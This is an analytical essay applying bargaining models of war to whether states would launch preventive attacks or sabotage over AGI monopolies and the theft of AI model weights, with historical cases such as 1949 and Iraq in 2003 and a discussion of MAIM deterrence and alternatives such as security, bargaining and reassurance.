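A state could attack to stop another from becoming the only one with AGI, or to remain the only one itself. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to start one to preserve their own monopoly than to prevent another state's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, discusses preventive attacks, a wider category that can include strikes that do not lead to war.

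Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that they use to assess the risk. Each has a close equivalent in the bargaining models:

- The characteristics of the expected shift in power correspond to how far and how fast p will rise.
- The effectiveness of an attack determines how likely it is to succeed and how long the results will last.
- The costs of an attack correspond to d.
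- The belief that conflict is inevitable covers both a later war and excessive demands from a stronger rival. Those demands are what a declining state fears in Fearon's 1995 model.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark takes this to mean that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind may think it still has time to catch up.

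The bargaining model alone does not explain why preserving a monopoly would be the more dangerous case. Suppose a monopoly gives the leading state a 0.9 chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the stake, so that fighting is worth 0.81 of the stake to it. Without the monopoly, each state has an even chance in a war that destroys half the stake, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. A patient leading state would fight to keep its monopoly, because after losing it the state could expect at most 0.75 in peace, with the rival able to get 0.25 by fighting. But the rival has an equally strong reason to attack before the monopoly exists, because it could get 0.25 by fighting then and expect at most 0.19 in peace afterward.

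One plausible explanation for the difference is that a rival attacking to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built. A government that already has AGI can see what the technology does, so it is less likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Its attack may also be more likely to succeed, because AGI can help plan and carry it out.

This finding is bad news for a leading state that fears theft, because theft could end its monopoly. If the state thought its AI had given it a decisive but temporary advantage, the prospect of theft would create pressure to use that advantage while it lasted. Fearon's argument implies that this is much less likely. If a monopoly on AGI does not make war with a nuclear rival less destructive, the leading state can expect only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from fighting. Adding the rival's 0.25 gives 0.70, so peace is possible.

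The finding also applies only if there is a monopoly to preserve. A state a few months ahead of its rival would gain little from an attack, unless it expected those months to bring an advantage that the rival could never overcome.

The possibility of theft could make one kind of preventive war less likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to follow quickly and make better use of the technology. China would then prioritize spying on American research, and attacking it would be counterproductive. Perfect security for American models would rule out stealing them and might give a rival that feared permanent inferiority more reason to attack. A leading state that protects its models therefore has less reason to start a preventive war but may give its rival more reason to start one.

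## When would a theft, or the fear of one, give the leading state a reason to attack?

The leading state has the strongest reason to attack after it discovers a theft but before the rival turns the stolen AI model into power. Before a theft, it faces only a risk, which in the commitment-problem model justifies war only if the risk is high or the state is very patient. Once the rival has turned the stolen AI into power, it is too late for an attack to prevent the shift. The period between discovery and the shift may be short, the rival will try to hide the theft, and an attack cannot take back a copied file.

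The table applies the earlier test to each situation, again with invented numbers. War destroys a tenth of the stake, and using the stolen model raises the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. War is certain if the test value is above 0.1.

| Situation | Rival's expected chance of winning later | Test value, δ = 0.95 | Test value, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent yearly risk of theft, looking one year ahead | 0.34 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
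| 20 per cent yearly risk of theft, looking five years ahead | 0.434 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
| Theft discovered, power shifts next year | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| Conversion complete, no further growth | 0.5 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

### Before a theft

Suppose the leading state thinks the rival has a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing its model and putting it to use. The rival's expected chance of winning next year is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34. Gradual diffusion that raised the rival's chance by 0.04 a year would give the same figure.

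After the first year, the rival's expected chance of winning rises more slowly with a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft than with diffusion. After five years it would reach 0.5 with diffusion but only 0.434 with the risk of theft, because there is still about a one in three chance that the rival has stolen nothing. With δ at 0.99, the five-year test value for theft is 0.102, barely enough to make war certain, compared with 0.158 for diffusion. With δ at 0.95, the value for theft is 0.033, well short of the threshold. The fear of theft is therefore a weaker reason for war than diffusion that starts at the same pace.

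The five-year test understates the leading state's reason to attack, though, because it lets that state keep the whole stake for five years even if the theft happens in the first. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) uses a stricter condition for peace. In its model, one state has a new military technology, and the other may acquire it in any year through its own research or espionage. The second state demands a better deal as soon as it has the technology.

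With the numbers used here, their reasoning compares fighting now with waiting one more year:

- Waiting gives the leading state at most the whole stake for that year, which is 0.37 more than the 0.63 it would get by fighting.
- If the theft happens during the year, the leading state can keep only 0.55 a year from then on, instead of 0.63. Losing 0.08 in every later year costs it 1.52 in total if δ is 0.95, or 7.92 if δ is 0.99.

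With δ at 0.95, the leading state attacks if the yearly risk of theft is above 0.37/1.52, or about 24 per cent. With δ at 0.99, a risk of about 5 per cent is enough. At that rate, a theft would take about 20 years on average to happen. The very patient state goes to war over such a remote threat only because the model assumes that winning removes the risk for ever.

Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in New Zealand to show how the fear that a new weapon will spread can lead to war. In the early nineteenth century, northern Maori tribes got muskets from European traders before the southern tribes did, and began to attack them. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes expected the traders to reach their enemies soon, and fought while they still had the advantage. Old feuds and the demand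 for captives also drove the raids, so the fear that muskets would spread was probably only part of the cause. The northern tribes also had little to fear from opponents without guns, whereas a leading state in AI would be attacking a nuclear power.

The model also suggests that states rarely fight over a technology that nobody can yet describe. Most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly, so a state that knows nothing about the next one should expect a small effect. A government worried about the theft of an AI model that its companies have not yet built is in roughly this position. Once the AI model exists, the government can test it, and would have more reason to worry about theft if the test revealed a large military advantage.

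### Watching and waiting

The risk of theft may grow over time as the rival's spies get into more systems. Bas and Coe show that the leading state should wait while the risk is low, as it does before a delayed jump in Krainin's model, and attack if the risk becomes high enough. The rival may succeed during the wait, so a state can lose its monopoly peacefully even though it would have attacked if the risk had become high enough.

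They think this may have happened in 1949. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb by 1953 and thought a test in 1951 or 1952 unlikely. The agencies were wrong partly because they did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. On this account, American leaders put off preparing for war because they thought they had years left. They rearmed after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, and reached the strength they wanted in about two years, so they could have done it earlier.

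Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show whether the late estimate mattered, since the cost of a war might have deterred the United States anyway. Their account is still useful for thinking about AI, because the spying both sped up the Soviet programme and made American estimates of it wrong. A government that judges a rival's progress by the rival's own research will underestimate it if the rival is secretly using stolen work.

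In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model one state that can invest in a nuclear weapons programme and a second that sees the first's efforts and progress imperfectly. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the second state waits until the weapon seems close and then attacks. How fast the programme advances and when the second state finds out both depend on chance, so the result may be a surprise weapon, a crisis over suspected progress or a war fought by mistake. They report that intelligence estimates of a programme's progress explain most of the historical encounters between states seeking nuclear weapons and states that might have attacked them.

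They also find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek the weapon. One plausible reason is that a state that trusts its monitoring can let another state's programme continue for longer. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that sabotage and the ability to attack can also backfire.

In the earlier example, suppose the leading state might discover a theft in time to attack while the rival's chance of winning is still 0.3. With δ at 0.99 and a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft, it would attack at once if it had no chance of discovering a theft in time. If it expected to catch more than about 77 per cent of thefts in time, it would do better to wait. Good detection therefore makes war before a theft less likely, but only by making war after a theft more likely.

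### Between discovery and conversion

If the leading state discovers a theft before conversion, it faces the whole jump from 0.3 to 0.5 rather than just the risk of a jump. The test value is well above 0.1 for both levels of patience, so the model predicts war.

Bas and Coe recognise that a state is vulnerable after it has built its first bomb and before it has an arsenal, but they leave this period out of their account of 1949 because they assume that once a shift becomes visible, it happens too quickly to stop. The Soviet Union also recognised this vulnerability, and delayed its test until it had enough material for more bombs. A state that steals a model has the same reason to keep quiet until it is using the model effectively, and it doesn't have to conduct a test that others could detect.

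The conversion lag must also be neither too short nor too long for the leading state to have both time and reason to attack. A rival that wants to use the model to break into computer networks may need only weeks to start. If it wants better weapons or a more productive economy, the lag may be years, but its power then rises gradually. With δ at 0.95, the test already allows peace if the rise takes four years. A longer lag also lets the leading state wait and see whether the rival is making progress.

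Governments often discover espionage slowly. In 2020 Russian intelligence entered the networks of several American government agencies through an update to SolarWinds software. A private company, FireEye, found the intrusion about nine months after the first infected updates went out. If a theft of model weights stayed hidden for that long, a rival seven months behind would have built an equivalent model itself by then.

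The victim of an AI theft would probably be a company, which would have to detect the theft, work out what was taken and tell the government. Officials would then have to decide which country was responsible and whether it could use the model. Each step takes time and leaves room for doubt, and a government would want to be sure before starting a war over the theft.

### What an attack would have to destroy

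A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Once a rival's intelligence service has the model, it can keep copies in any number of places. It could promise to delete them, but nobody could check that it had. By contrast, a state that gives up a nuclear weapons programme can hand over its enriched uranium and let inspectors watch it dismantle the equipment.

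An attack on the rival would therefore have to destroy the computing power needed to run the model, or overthrow the government that stole it. A war to overthrow the government of a nuclear power could easily destroy half of what is at stake, and if war is that destructive, no shift in power makes it certain. Destroying computing power seems less extreme, but it might not be enough, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. If China could run 10,000 copies of a stolen model and an attack destroyed nine-tenths of its chips, it could still run 1,000. Having so few copies would severely limit the model's use in the economy, but they might be enough to find flaws in American software. An attack on China would also not destroy the chips that its companies rent abroad.

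Nobody knows how difficult it would be to shut down a rival's AI development. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that a government's willingness to strike depends on the difficulty. It might accept the risks if one drone were enough, but it would never invade China to destroy a data centre.

If the rival can recover, a war to stop a one-year jump is worthwhile only if it holds the rival back for at least seven years, as in the earlier calculation with δ at 0.95. With δ at 0.99 the minimum is six years, so being much more patient makes little difference when the gains are temporary. Holding the rival back for six years would mean crippling its own AI research as well as its use of the stolen model, because gradual diffusion would otherwise bring it to the same level within months. A leading state prepared to do that would have had much the same reason to attack before the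 theft, so the theft would mainly affect when it attacked.

A limited strike could do less harm than a war, so it might be worth making for a shorter delay. Suppose the leading state sets the terms of the bargain and gets 0.73 of each year's stake before the shift and 0.55 after it. Ignoring discounting, delaying the shift by two years is worth 0.36 of a year's stake to the leading state. To avoid the strike, the rival can offer its own share of this year's stake, 0.27. The leading state would still gain by striking if it lost less than 0.09 from the strike. That leaves almost no room for the risk of escalation, because a 1 per cent chance of a war in which it lost nine years' worth of the stake is an expected loss of 0.09. Bas and Coe point out that a state may also have to repeat limited attacks.

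### When the rival chooses whether to rise

A rival that steals a model chooses to become stronger, and it can consider the leading state's likely reaction first. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that decides whether to build up its military power while an opponent decides whether to attack.

If the opponent can see the state's decision to build up, they find that peace prevails. The state does not begin a build-up large enough to provoke a preventive war, because the opponent would attack before it was complete. The state may begin a smaller one, which the opponent will tolerate because the shift in power is not worth a war. Large, rapid shifts in power do not lead to war in this case because the threat of war prevents them.

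A state may be tempted to complete a build-up in secret if its opponent might fail to see it. The opponent knows this, and may attack without proof that a build-up is under way. In Debs and Monteiro's model, preventive war therefore requires uncertainty, and some of the wars are mistakes because there was no build-up.

Their condition for deterrence is that the chance of a build-up going unseen, multiplied by what the state would gain from it, is no more than the build-up costs. In the running example with δ at 0.95, a successful theft raises what the rival could get by fighting from 0.27 to 0.45 a year. The extra 0.18 a year starts next year and is worth 3.42 in total. A weapons programme that brought the same gain and cost a full year's stake would tempt the rival only if the chance of detection was below about 71 per cent. A theft that cost a twentieth of a year's stake would tempt it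 if the chance was below about 98.5 per cent.

The rival is easier to deter if it benefits from peace. These figures assume that the leading state takes the whole surplus, so the rival gets no more from peace than from war. If the rival took the surplus instead, it would get 0.37 a year in peace and lose 0.10 of that in a war. A 62 per cent chance of detection would then deter even the cheap theft. But deterrence depends on the rival believing that the leading state would attack. If Chinese leaders do not believe that the United States would fight a nuclear power over a stolen model, better detection alone will not deter them.

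### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq. The American government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

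Debs and Monteiro argue that American leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would greatly change the balance of power, expected to lose little in a war, and could not be sure of detecting a secret programme. The lack of evidence of a programme therefore did not protect Iraq. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective a preventive war is likely to be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that has no weapons programme.

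A calculation with the same numbers shows why. Suppose the leading state has no proof of a theft, it sets the terms of the bargain, and δ is 0.95. Peace is worth 14.6 to it if the rival is innocent and 11.18 if the rival has secretly stolen the model. Fighting now is worth 12.6, so the leading state attacks if it thinks the chance of a theft is above 58 per cent. If war destroyed a twentieth of the stake instead of a tenth, that threshold would fall to 28 per cent, and the leading state could attack a rival that was probably innocent.

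The explanation fits Iraq only in part. The inspectors were still working and had asked for more time, and waiting a few months would have reduced the uncertainty with little military disadvantage. A government that mainly wanted to find out whether Iraq had a programme would probably have waited. Lake emphasises domestic politics and misperception, which help explain why the American government did not. The government also badly misjudged the cost of the war, and the decision to attack depends on what leaders expect a war to cost.

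### How a covert theft differs from a weapons programme

A nuclear programme takes years and needs mines, reactors or enrichment plants, so satellites and inspectors have many chances to find it. A test is also hard to hide. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to follow, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap and capable models. Stealing weights might take days and leave the rival's data centres looking unchanged. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that such a cheap and hidden act is difficult to deter.

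False alarms would also be likely. If a Chinese model suddenly improved, the cause could be theft, distillation or good research, and American officials might not be able to tell which. An innocent rival would have no good way to clear itself. Iraq could open its buildings to inspectors, but a country can't prove that it has no copy of a file. The rival might be able to show how it trained its new model, but only by revealing methods it would rather keep secret.

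A report described in War on the Rocks (2025) concluded that China's intelligence services probably already have access to important American intellectual property, including model weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. If American leaders privately agree with the report, their restraint suggests that they think the shift in power is small or that a war would not be worth fighting. Their restraint would also show Chinese leaders that stealing a model does not lead to war.

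Uncertainty can also favour peace. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the leading state knows how much a successful build-up would change the balance and is unsure only whether one is happening. If it suspected the theft of an AI model, the leading state would be unsure about both. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a theft has happened and a 50 per cent chance that a stolen model would raise p to 0.5, with no effect otherwise. The chance of a real shift is then 40 per cent, below the 58 per cent needed for war in the example.

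### After conversion

Once the rival is using the stolen model effectively, the leading state has lost the advantage it might have fought to protect. Bas and Coe show that when both states have a technology and expect no further shift in power, they will not fight, and will revise the existing division at most once. In the example, the bargaining range moves from 0.27–0.37 to 0.45–0.55, so a rival that previously received 0.3 of the stake can now insist on at least 0.45. The leading state will resent this, but it would be worse off if it went to war.

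The leading state might still retaliate to punish the rival or discourage another theft. That would not be preventive war, because the attack would not stop the rival from becoming stronger. The leading state would gain only if the attack changed what the rival or some other country did next.

A preventive motive can return if the rival is likely to keep growing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could speed up Chinese AI research and help China achieve lasting parity with the United States. If p is already 0.5, parity alone would give the leading state no new reason to fight. War would be certain only if p rose within a year from 0.5 to above 0.64 with δ at 0.95, or above 0.62 with δ at 0.99. The rival would have to overtake the leading state by a clear margin. A stolen model could help it do that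 only if it also had enough chips and good researchers.

The leading state will also build a better model, which the rival may try to steal. After discovering the first theft, the leading state might raise its estimate of the risk of another. If a very patient state raised its estimate of the yearly risk from 2 to 10 per cent, it would cross the 5 per cent threshold. This assumes that the next theft would also raise the rival's chance of winning by 0.2 and that a war would end the threat for good. The second assumption is no more realistic here than it was before.

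### The rival's own reason to attack

A theft can also make war less likely by reducing the rival's fear of being left behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state project to build superintelligence is likely to provoke threats or military action from adversaries. Suppose the leading state is about to raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.95. The rival is then the declining state, and with δ at 0.95 the test value for an attack by the rival is 0.182, so war is certain. If the rival steals the model and this limits the leading state's rise to 0.75, the value falls to 0.011 and peace becomes possible. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries may need less reassurance if they expect an American advantage to be temporary, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would keep any such advantage short. The leading state would lose most of the gain it had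 hoped for, but in the bargaining model this gives it no reason for preventive war, because its chance of winning would still rise slightly.

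## What could states do instead of fighting?

A leading state that fears losing an AI model is usually better off protecting the model than attacking the rival that might steal it. It can also sabotage the rival's AI work, bargain over how much power the rival gains, or strengthen its own defences so that a stolen model does less harm. In the bargaining model, these options change the likelihood, size or speed of the shift in power, the losses from acting, or either state's ability to make a promise the other will believe. The examples again use invented numbers.

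### Protecting the models

In the running example, the leading state gets 0.73 of the stake a year in peace if it sets the terms, and 0.63 a year from war. It would therefore rather pay for perfect security than fight, if that costs less than a tenth of the stake a year. Real security is worth less because it leaves some risk of theft, after which the state stops paying and gets 0.55 a year. The table shows the most the state could pay each year and still do better than by going to war.

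| Yearly risk of theft that remains | Most worth paying, δ = 0.95 | Most worth paying, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 per cent | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| 2 per cent | 0.070 | War is better even if security is free |
| 5 per cent | 0.024 | War is better even if security is free |

Suppose the stake were worth 1 per cent of American national output, or about $300 billion a year. If security cut the risk to 2 per cent, a leading state with a δ of 0.95 would do better to spend up to $21 billion a year on security than to fight. That is a little less than NASA's budget, and protecting the models of a handful of companies would probably cost less than $21 billion a year.

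The figures for δ = 0.99 make security look worse than it is, because the model again assumes that winning a war permanently removes the risk of theft.

A state that could eventually protect its models might still fight over their loss because it might not have time to protect them first. RAND estimated in 2024 that defending weights against the most capable states would take several years, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers security that could keep out a superpower implausible. But the leading state can put off training a model until it has a safer place to keep it. A three-month delay would shorten its lead of about seven months to about four, a much smaller loss than it would suffer in a war.

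Divided responsibility is probably a bigger obstacle. Strict security slows a company's researchers and helps its competitors, while much of the damage from a theft falls on the rest of the country. Companies will therefore spend too little on security unless the government pays for it or requires it. A government could then consider war over a theft its own companies could have prevented cheaply.

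A government also cannot easily tell whether its security is working, since thefts may go undetected. And security does not slow the rival's own research, so it cannot reassure a state patient enough to fight over gradual diffusion.

### Sabotage

A state can damage a rival's AI projects without starting a war, for example by corrupting a training run or cutting a data centre's power supply. Such an attack would destroy much less than a war. If it destroys 2 per cent of the stake, d is 0.02 and the threshold d/(1 − d) is about 0.02. A very patient state would then act over a rise of about two percentage points in the rival's chance of winning, compared with about eleven points if war destroys 10 per cent of the stake.

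That threshold depends on the attack settling the dispute for good, as a war does in the model, but sabotage only gains time. By the same calculation as for a limited strike, a six-month delay is worth 0.09 of a year's stake to the leading state. Subtracting 0.02 for the operation itself leaves a gain of 0.07. A 0.8 per cent chance of a war that leaves the state worse off by nine years' worth of the stake would cancel that gain.

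The rival would lose about as much from the delay as the leading state would gain, so it could offer a concession worth 0.09 to prevent the sabotage. Both states would be better off, because they would avoid the cost of the operation and the risk of escalation. But sabotage is easy to deny, and the rival knows that the leading state could take the concession and carry out the sabotage anyway. This is another commitment problem, with less at stake but a promise that is even harder to check.

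RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result using game theory. It first models the United States and China as playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. Cooperation is especially hard in a single round, and the paper later considers repeated play. Players who expect to meet again can cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. For AI, this would require each government to know whether a failed training run was sabotage and, if so, who was responsible.

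### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs or destroying its data centres.

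The state making the threat is usually the one that is behind. China, for instance, might threaten an American project because it expects to become the declining state if the project succeeds. But the same reasoning applies to any pair of rivals, so a leading state could also threaten a rival that was about to use a stolen model to overtake it.

MAIM relies on the mechanism in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state does not begin a large build-up that its opponent can see and would attack. MAIM therefore requires each side to see what the other is doing. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, under the proposal states would observe each other's projects, communicate and verify, develop effective means of sabotage, and build data centres in rural areas where an attack would not kill civilians.

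In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will work into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

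Critics mainly object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but AI progress has no equivalent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) likewise warns that AGI may emerge gradually and in ways rivals cannot observe. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

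Governments could also misread what they see. AI Frontiers describes how a state may miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Satellites can find large data centres, but the number of chips in them is a poor guide to how capable the next model will be. A state that learned to train better models with the same chips could pull ahead without building new data centres.

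Delaney lists some replies to these objections. A threat can deter even if its trigger is vague. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia still has reason to be careful. A state can also make its limits clearer by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They focus on fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. This is a more specific threshold than superintelligence, although Delaney thinks it is still fuzzy.

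These replies make it plausible that the threat would have some effect on a cautious government, but they do less to answer the worry about escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that each side would study the other's AI work with near paranoia, and that the result could be a hair-trigger balance. Mazarr also thinks MAIM is the opposite of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. A state that finishes its superintelligence before its rival attacks may also be able to block the attack, so the rival has a reason to attack early.

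In the bargaining model, when a state would lose little by sabotaging a rival, its threat to do so is more believable, which can discourage the rival from trying to pull ahead. But false alarms also become more common, for the same reason they do when a state would lose little by going to war. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well each side can see what the other is doing.

### Would the threat stop a thief?

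Sabotage works best against training, which needs many chips in a few places for months. A stolen model has already been trained, so the threat of sabotage is more useful against the next model the thief tries to train.

Whether the threat could deter the theft itself depends on how long the rival would benefit from stealing the model. In the running example, the rival loses 0.05 by carrying out the theft and gains 0.18 a year, which is worth 3.42 if the gain lasts forever. Sabotage that delays the gain by a year only reduces that value to 3.25.

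But if the rival would reach the same level on its own in seven months, the theft is worth only about 0.105. It would no longer be worthwhile if, within about three months of the theft, the leading state could stop the rival from using the model and keep it from doing so until the seven months were up. Sabotage might achieve that, while a war would be far out of proportion to that goal. The leading state would have difficulty discovering the theft in time, given that the SolarWinds intrusion went unnoticed for about nine months.

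In MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues include theft as a step in the escalation between AI powers. Delaney thinks theft could instead make sabotage unnecessary, because a state that can keep stealing models has less reason to fear being left behind.

Advice on securing AI projects depends on the outcome one wants. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security, because weaker security lets rivals see what the projects are doing and makes cyberattacks more effective, so rivals have less need for missiles. People who want the United States to race ahead should favour hardened data centres and a firm commitment to retaliate. A leading state that mainly fears theft will also want strong security, even though it makes the state's intentions harder for others to judge.

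### Bargaining over power itself

In most of the models, the two states can divide territory, money or influence, but neither can change the growth of the rising state's power. Fearon remarks in his 1995 article that the motive for preventive war can disappear if states can transfer the sources of their strength. A rising state that cannot promise to use its power gently might be able to give up some of it instead.

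*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) asks why a rising state would let a commitment problem develop when it could avoid a war by reducing its own future power. In the paper's model, shifts in power never lead to war when both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over whatever determines their power. If war happens, such negotiations must have been impossible or too burdensome.

In the running example, with δ at 0.95 and d at 0.1, war is certain if the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5 next year, but not if it rises only to 0.43. Peace would therefore be possible if the rival could give up about a third of its gain. The rival would still come out ahead, because fighting next year would be worth about 0.39 a year to it, compared with 0.27 now. The leading state could also get more from this arrangement than from a war.

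Governments have sometimes accepted limits on their military power by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in a ratio of about 5 to 5 to 3. Battleships were few, huge and slow to build, so each navy could count the others'. Japan later left the treaty, but it gave two years' notice, and a new fleet would have taken years to build.

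Chadefaux gives three reasons why states may fail to make such deals: third parties, domestic politics, and the difficulty of exchanging one source of power for another. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one neighbour, for example, also becomes weaker against the others. Similarly, China could hardly limit its military use of AI against the United States without also limiting it against other countries.

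A stolen model would be much harder to bargain over than a battleship. The rival would have to admit the theft, which could bring sanctions or worse, and it could not prove it had deleted every copy. It could let inspectors count the chips in its data centres, and a limit on chips would restrict how many copies it could run. But the same chips run its own models, so a limit strict enough to make the stolen model useless would also cripple its AI industry. The rival could also evade the limit by hiding a small data centre.

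An agreement covering all powerful models, whatever their origin, would not require any state to admit that it had stolen one. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. Because any such agreement would depend on verification, he recommends researching it whether or not one supports MAIM.

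The leading state could also let the rival use its best model over the internet while keeping the weights at home. The rival would then gain less by stealing the model, and the leading state could withdraw access if the rival abused it, as with the small concessions in Fearon's model of territory. The offer would work better for medicine or industry than for weapons, because no army would want to depend on a service that its enemy could switch off. Access would also give the rival more opportunity to distil the model.

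A stolen lead is short-lived, which also makes promises easier to keep. Suppose the rival now gets 0.3 of the stake each year and promises not to use the stolen model to demand 0.45. If the model would let it get the larger share indefinitely, it would gain the equivalent of three years' stake by breaking the promise, with δ at 0.95. If the stolen model stayed ahead of the rival's own models for only seven months, the gain would be less than a tenth of one year's stake. The threat of losing some trade might then be enough to make the rival keep its promise, as long as the leading state could detect a violation.

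### Promising not to exploit an advantage

The leading state can also try to make its rival less afraid of it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They see this restraint as protecting the United States, because even a war it would probably win could do it enormous harm. They compare it to points in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

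They identify two difficulties with such a promise. One is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the country far more powerful. The other is that a government's aims may change, because new leaders take office or power changes what the existing leaders want. An adversary could believe an American president's promise and still worry that the next president might not keep it.

A government can try to make its promise believable by making it more damaging to break. For example, it can promise in public, so that voters and allies will hold it to its word. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and other states might no longer have much power to punish the country. Spending money just to show good faith may not be convincing either, because an aggressive government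 would gladly spend the same amount and wait for its chance.

Suppose the leading state gets 0.7 of the stake and AI raises its chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.95. It could then insist on at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the stake. With δ at 0.95, the extra 0.155 a year adds up to 3.1 years' worth of the stake, so the penalty for breaking a promise to keep the old division would have to be at least that large. With δ at 0.99, the penalty would have to be at least 15.5 years' worth.

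Patell and Guest therefore also consider actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample other countries, even if it wanted to. These include building respect for their sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, using hardware to keep models from having certain abilities, and changing who may authorise the models' use. Delaney describes a strong version, in which American models would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a model without this rule. He thinks the United States might be unwilling to accept such strict limits.

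Theft may help this plan a little, because a rival with a stolen copy could test whether the model really refused such requests, which a public statement could not prove. But the rival would not know whether the United States had another model without the rule, and it could retrain its own copy to remove the rule. That copy would then be more dangerous to the United States than the original was to the rival.

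Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance as a basis for peace. They argue that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use it peacefully. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against them. But adversaries may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. A government that gave each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Modest reassurance might be enough to stop such a government from starting a war.

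AI companies could undermine this reassurance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power. If a government promises restraint, foreign officials may pay more attention to what its AI companies say about winning the race.

### Making a theft matter less

The leading state can also prepare in case its rival obtains a powerful model. If stronger networks and better defences limit the rival's chance of winning with the stolen model to 0.4 instead of 0.5, peace becomes possible with δ at 0.95, as the earlier test showed. This works even if the leading state does not detect the theft, and the same defences help if the rival develops the model itself.

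Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race in which each state expects the first to reach AGI to gain a huge and lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than try to win it or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

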